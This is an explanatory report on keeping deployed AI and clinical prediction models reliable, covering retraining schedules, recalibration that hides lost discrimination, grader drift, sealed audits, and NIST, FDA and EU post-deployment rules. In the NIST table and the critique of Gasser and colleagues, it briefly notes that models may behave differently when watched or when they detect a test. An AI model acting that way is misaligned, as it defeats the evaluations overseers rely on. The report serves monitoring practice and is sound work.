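Several comparisons suggest that retraining helps when a model has drifted. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia and retrained a model at different intervals. The bed error is the average gap between the predicted and actual number of admissions for a day.

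| Retraining | AUROC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining monthly worked about as well as retraining weekly and needed a quarter of the computing. Without retraining, the error rose from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day. The AUROC would have been a poor guide to when to retrain, since it was the same whether the model was retrained weekly or every three years.

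Monthly retraining isn't right for every system. Much of the drift in Perth came after COVID-19 became widespread there in early 2022, so a hospital that retrained soon afterward might have needed few other updates. Williams and colleagues didn't test recalibration alone, which might have been a simpler way to correct much of the bed error.

Instead of updating a model on a fixed schedule, a team can update it only when monitoring shows a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Researchers followed it for six years and updated it this way, retraining it once and recalibrating it twice. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overpredicted risk.

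Updating a model that hasn't drifted may not improve it. For example, the stable suicide-risk model that Ma and colleagues cite gained no consistent advantage from yearly rebuilding. All of these comparisons measure predictions, mostly on stored records, so they don't show that maintaining a model improved patients' outcomes.

### When the monitor becomes the target

A team that recalibrates every week can make its monitor look perfect while the model gets worse. In one example, a model initially scores 100 high-risk patients and 900 others each week. Over a year, its inputs lose most of their connection to the outcome.

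| | At launch | A year later, no update | A year later, new intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, high-risk group | 34% | 34% | 28% |
| Events in the high-risk group | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Predicted risk, other patients | 4% | 4% | 3.1% |
| Events among other patients | 36 | 46 | 46 |
| Observed / expected events | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The new intercept brings the ratio back to 1, but the model still ranks patients barely better than chance. If the team had updated the intercept weekly, the ratio would have stayed close to 1 all year and no alarm would have gone off. A ratio near 1 was some evidence that the model still worked until the team recalibrated, but now it is evidence only that the recalibration ran. This is a causal Goodhart failure, because the team acts directly on the metric.

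Adding a slope to the update doesn't solve the problem. The two groups would get perfectly calibrated risks of 10% and 5.1%, but the AUROC would still be 0.54. However, the fitted slope would be about 0.29, which shows that the original risks had become far too extreme. A team can therefore record every correction, keep scoring the original model alongside the updated one, and monitor at least one measure that the updates don't adjust, such as the AUROC.

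In their surgery study, Davis and colleagues found something similar in real data. They trained three models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals, then tracked the models through 2023 in a dataset of 1.7 million operations. An automatic monitor triggered a recalibration whenever calibration got worse, which happened twice for the model predicting deaths, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmissions.

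Calibration stayed stable for deaths and pneumonia, but accuracy at the chosen risk threshold did not recover. The readmission model regained both, but by the end it identified a smaller share of readmitted patients than it had at the start. The updates also did not help all patients equally. The pneumonia model's accuracy had fallen further for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration improved it for both without closing the gap. The same model's calibration improved more for men, who made up 91% of cases, than for women.

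The monitor kept average calibration steady, as intended. A hospital that also cares about missed cases or particular groups has to measure those separately.

### Language models and their surroundings

A deployed AI system can get worse even if nobody changes its language model. In early 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. According to LeadDev, one was a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning during a session. Another was an instruction that limited replies between tool calls to 25 words, which measurably reduced coding quality until Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different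 part of the traffic at a different time, so users described very different symptoms.

Pan and colleagues argue that test results apply only to the exact system tested, and that a new model, prompt, tool or workflow calls for a retest of whatever it affects. A company that uses another company's model therefore needs to record the model version with every result and regularly run a fixed set of tasks, since the supplier may update the model without notice. An agent that alters its own memory or settings also needs retesting each time it keeps a change.

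The retest has to be large enough to detect a realistic drop. If an agent passes 80% of tasks and a new prompt lowers that to 75%, a test with 200 separate tasks for each version could easily miss the drop, because the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. With about 550 tasks for each version, the drop would be two standard errors. Running both versions on the same tasks, with several attempts at each, reduces the number of tasks needed because differences in difficulty cancel out.

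Tests should also give the system as many attempts as it gets in actual use. Gallifant and colleagues had their agent carry out key stages three times and used another model to settle disagreements. This raised its F1 on stored notes from 0.78 to 0.92 and roughly doubled the cost, from 1.1 to 2.1 cents a note. Someone who tested only the cheaper single-run version would learn little about the version in use.

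### Fresh tasks from real use

Even a careful retest can miss a fault if its tasks don't resemble what users do. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic report on three bugs that degraded Claude's answers. The company's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

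Testers can keep a test current by regularly adding private tasks from recent real work, with users' permission and without personal details. New tasks are less likely to have appeared in the system's training data, and they reflect changes in the work. They also make it harder to compare one month with the next, because a lower score may only mean that the tasks were harder. To tell whether the tasks got harder or the system got worse, testers can keep some old tasks in each round and run the previous version of the system on the new ones.

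User complaints are worth counting too, because in both of Anthropic's cases they revealed a problem that its tests had missed. But they need to be measured as a rate, such as complaints per thousand tasks, or growth in use will look like a decline in quality.

### Checking the grader

Automated graders can drift as well. Consider an agent that does 80% of its tasks correctly and a grading model that passes 95% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work. The measured score is

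0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%

If an update to the grader makes it pass 30% of incorrect work, the score rises to 82% even though the agent hasn't changed. The best protection is to test every new version of the grader, before anyone relies on it, on a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, including known failures. People should also grade a few recent answers each month, since the agent may start to make new kinds of mistakes.

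*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collects cases in which the measurements looked normal while a system was failing. In one, a bug in a popular library for training language models miscalculated part of each update. The training scores looked healthy, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were "silent", meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual review. The sample contains only incidents that became public and one researcher selected them, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how common silent failures are.

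### Sealed audit metrics

A sealed audit metric is one that developers never use to choose between versions. Someone outside the team holds the tasks, runs them on the finished system and reports the score. In the earlier example of ten equally good versions, the winner would average 80% on the sealed tasks instead of 82.8%.

Keeping audit tasks secret protects the score less each time the audit is reused. A developer who keeps changing a system and retaking the audit until it passes is selecting for a high audit score, even without seeing the tasks. The auditor can limit the number of attempts, publish every attempt and replace the tasks periodically. For small organisations, these measures may cost more than the system is worth.

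The argument for sealed audits rests on the statistics of selection and on what has happened to public benchmarks, but it lacks a comparison between companies that use these audits and similar companies that don't. Regular retests and grader checks for agents also lack such a comparison. Support for them comes mainly from accounts of past failures and from proposals like Pan and colleagues'.

### Retiring a metric

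Leaked answers and scores close to the maximum are easy signs to spot that a metric has become less useful. A metric that holds steady but has stopped tracking the target is harder to notice. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy still validly measured right answers, so the system needed an additional metric more than a replacement.

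A tester can check whether the routine metric still tracks reliability by comparing it, perhaps twice a year, with a slower, more direct measure, such as an expert review of 100 recent cases. If the review shows a clear decline and the metric doesn't, the metric should no longer be the basis for deciding whether to launch or keep a system. When a replacement is ready, running both metrics for a few months shows how the new scores relate to the old. Saving the system's inputs and outputs, where privacy rules allow, lets the tester calculate the new metric for earlier versions and see when the decline began.

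## What regulators and standards bodies ask for after deployment

Few of these measurements are compulsory. As of December 2026, the main US documents on monitoring AI after deployment are non-binding surveys, guidance and drafts. The European Union (EU) has passed binding rules for high-risk systems, but it has postponed the accuracy requirements until at least December 2027. The US documents and the EU rules both mostly leave the choice of metric to the company that sells the system.

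### NIST's survey of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) is a survey of the field for NIST. It draws on 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025 with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring.

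| Category | What it checks | A problem that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | No settled baselines, or thresholds for acting on a change |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and whether its outputs are good | Little research on how users change their behaviour |
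| Security | Attacks and misuse | Models that may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Few checks for breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | No agreed metrics for benefits |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A chatbot that starts giving wrong answers no longer works as intended, which is a functionality problem, but the report puts output quality under human factors.

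Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how and how often to monitor it, and who should be responsible. The correct answers needed to check outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law and the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easiest to find. A hospital would show the streetlight effect if it monitored only AUROC because its software already reported it.

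The terminology is also unsettled. "AI incident" has no clear definition, incident databases each use their own criteria, and some international standards don't match the EU's definition of an AI system. Participants asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and whether "continuous" should be taken literally. Two companies can therefore both claim to monitor continuously even if one checks its AI system's answers every week and the other checks only that its servers are running.

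The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each problem is. NIST chose whom to invite to the two smaller workshops, and staff took notes instead of recording the discussions. The report's findings are consistent with research on hospitals, where *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found that few papers on deployed models described ongoing monitoring.

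### The FDA's plans for AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI medical devices, according to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. A manufacturer that wants to update one may need a new application. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will judge their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one.

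RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, but *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final version to 18 August 2025. The plans are optional, and a manufacturer that never updates its model doesn't need one, even if the model is drifting.

The FDA's advice on monitoring is in a separate 67-page draft from January 2025, which covers a device's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft encourages manufacturers to monitor performance after sale so that they can identify problems such as drift. This guidance will still be a recommendation once it is final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it was still a draft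 in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months. An earlier FDA list had it in the second tier.

In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. A request for comment creates no duties. The only new draft among the FDA's top priorities for the coming year is about generative AI, which produces text or images. In an August discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA (2026) asked about monitoring after sale, among other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

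US law requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions linked to their devices. A gradual loss of calibration can easily go unreported, because no one can tell from a single patient's outcome that a predicted risk of 10% should have been 13%.

A national monitoring system would be more likely to detect it. Yesil reports that the FDA has hired ECRI, a patient safety organisation, to build one. Participating hospitals will contribute to the system, ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data, and the results will be public. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so those results are some way off. They may also look better than the national picture if the hospitals that join are those that already maintain their models well.

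### The EU's duties on accuracy and monitoring

The EU's 2024 AI Act creates binding duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The article's clause on feedback loops covers only systems that keep learning after sale, so it would not apply to a fixed sepsis model whose alerts change the outcomes later used to judge it.

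Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, to check that it still complies with the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy (reproduced in Springlex, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed when Article 15 starts to apply. The dates are now 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

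The start date for Article 72 is less clear. The amendment postpones parts of Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check compliance with. The amended Act also exempts systems that reach the market before those parts apply, unless their design later changes significantly. So even if Article 72 is formally in force, it probably has little practical effect before the later dates.

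The exemption for older systems is poorly suited to drift. The calibration of the four hospital models that Kopanitsa followed decayed even though nobody changed them. A similar model already on the European market could stay exempt, and its provider could keep selling new copies. If the provider significantly redesigned the model to fix the drift, the provider would take on the full set of duties. The main exception to the exemption is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

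The amendment also weakened the rules for monitoring plans. The original text required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*). The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let providers adapt their monitoring to their organisations, but this will also make the results harder to compare.

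Future standards may narrow the choice of metrics. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards explaining how providers can comply. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though some countries may still need to set up those authorities.

### Complying while reliability declines

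The documents differ most in what happens when performance falls. The EU rows describe the position once the duties apply.

| | What to measure | Who chooses the metric | Who sees the results | If performance falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-4 | Nothing required | Left open | Left open | Nothing required |
| FDA change plans | The effect of each planned update | Manufacturer, with FDA review | Manufacturer, and the FDA if it inspects | A failed update should not go out, but the plan doesn't force a repair |
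| FDA draft lifecycle guidance | Performance in use, including drift | Manufacturer | Mainly the manufacturer | Advice only |
| EU Article 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy | Provider, perhaps guided by standards | Customers see the declared level | Provider must correct or withdraw a system that no longer complies, and authorities can fine it |
| EU Article 72 | Continued compliance | Provider, in its monitoring plan | Provider, and authorities on request | The same, and the provider must report serious incidents |

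A provider that chooses its own metric can choose one that stays steady. Suppose the provider of a model like Kopanitsa's System A declares that the model's AUROC will stay above 0.75, and checks this every month. With System A's later figures, the model would pass because its AUROC is 0.78, despite a calibration slope of 0.71. An authority could argue that this is not an appropriate level of accuracy, but it would first have to discover the problem, which the provider's monthly figures would not show.

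Change plans can also allow a slow decline. If a plan permits any update whose AUROC is at most 0.01 below the previous version's, ten permitted updates could lower a model's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.72. FDA reviewers can prevent this by requiring a comparison with the original version. They would also need to check more than one metric, because frequent recalibration can hide a loss of discrimination.

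Article 72 of the EU AI Act refers to data that deployers, the organisations using the system, "may" provide. If hospitals don't send outcome labels back, a provider might monitor complaints and server faults, find nothing wrong, and not know whether the predictions are still right.

### Inquiry or fixed metrics

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that better metrics alone won't solve such problems, because companies and models adapt to any test that matters. They think oversight bodies should spend less effort on scoring AI systems and more on asking whether the scores still mean anything. They compare the problem to the Hubble Space Telescope, whose flawed mirror passed its tests before launch because the testing instruments were wrong.

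One proposal would change regulation in three ways. Regulators would specify how people make decisions about a system, who takes part, and what counts as evidence of harm, instead of setting a numerical target. They would use several metrics that limit one another, because a single combined score hides tradeoffs. They would also study why metrics fail. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause and expire unless someone shows that it still works. Warning signs that a metric is failing would include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, or benchmark gains that don't appear in real use.

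Gasser and colleagues overstate parts of their argument. They write that a model's performance adapts immediately while someone evaluates it, but a model's parameters ordinarily stay fixed during a test. Performance mostly adapts later, when developers train on similar tasks or pick the version with the best score. A separate problem is that a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Gasser and colleagues also treat the decay of metrics as inevitable, but Majka and El-Mhamdi's "benign" form of Goodhart's law and the stable ranking of ImageNet models are counterexamples.

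Their main example of the new approach, the FDA's change plans, doesn't support it well either. They say deployers must submit these plans, but it is manufacturers who use them, and only if they choose to. The plans also set the tests in advance, which makes them closer to fixed metrics than to oversight whose methods are open to question.

The case for fixed metrics is mostly practical, since buyers can compare products if every provider reports the same metric, calculated the same way. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that formal measurement would let regulators compare systems and apply risk analysis from engineering, but also stresses that what counts as a capability depends on how people measure it.

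Fixed metrics also take little work to check. If a yearly inquiry took five people two weeks per device, reviewing 1,600 devices would occupy about 350 people full-time. A computer can compare 1,600 calibration slopes with a limit almost instantly once hospitals have supplied the data. A limit is also easier to enforce, since deciding whether 0.71 is below 0.80 is much simpler for a court than deciding whether a company reflected seriously on its metrics.

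Gasser and colleagues use Volkswagen's emissions fraud to show how companies adapt to tests, but the case also shows the value of a fixed limit. Volkswagen's software detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran. Regulators could show how serious this was because the cars exceeded a numerical limit on the road. The weakness was that the test was predictable, and a regulator can change the test and keep the limit.

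But a regulator that set a fixed minimum for precision could also take away a useful hospital alert whose precision had fallen only because doctors were acting on it. Somebody has to investigate why precision fell before deciding what to do, the kind of inquiry Gasser and colleagues want.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act shows the risk of relying on procedure alone. It requires a process rather than a numerical target, and the provider runs that process itself. Gasser and colleagues would add independent reviews and several evaluators with different incentives, which would close some of the gaps. The reviewers would still need some fixed metrics, because they can detect that benchmark scores have diverged from real outcomes only by measuring both in the same way over time.

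The right balance between fixed limits on a metric and scheduled reviews of that metric depends on the system. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, calibration slope was still a good metric after two years, and a fixed limit on it would have exposed the decay. Public coding benchmarks stop being useful much sooner. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after five months, so a sunset clause with two years between reviews would have been far too slow.
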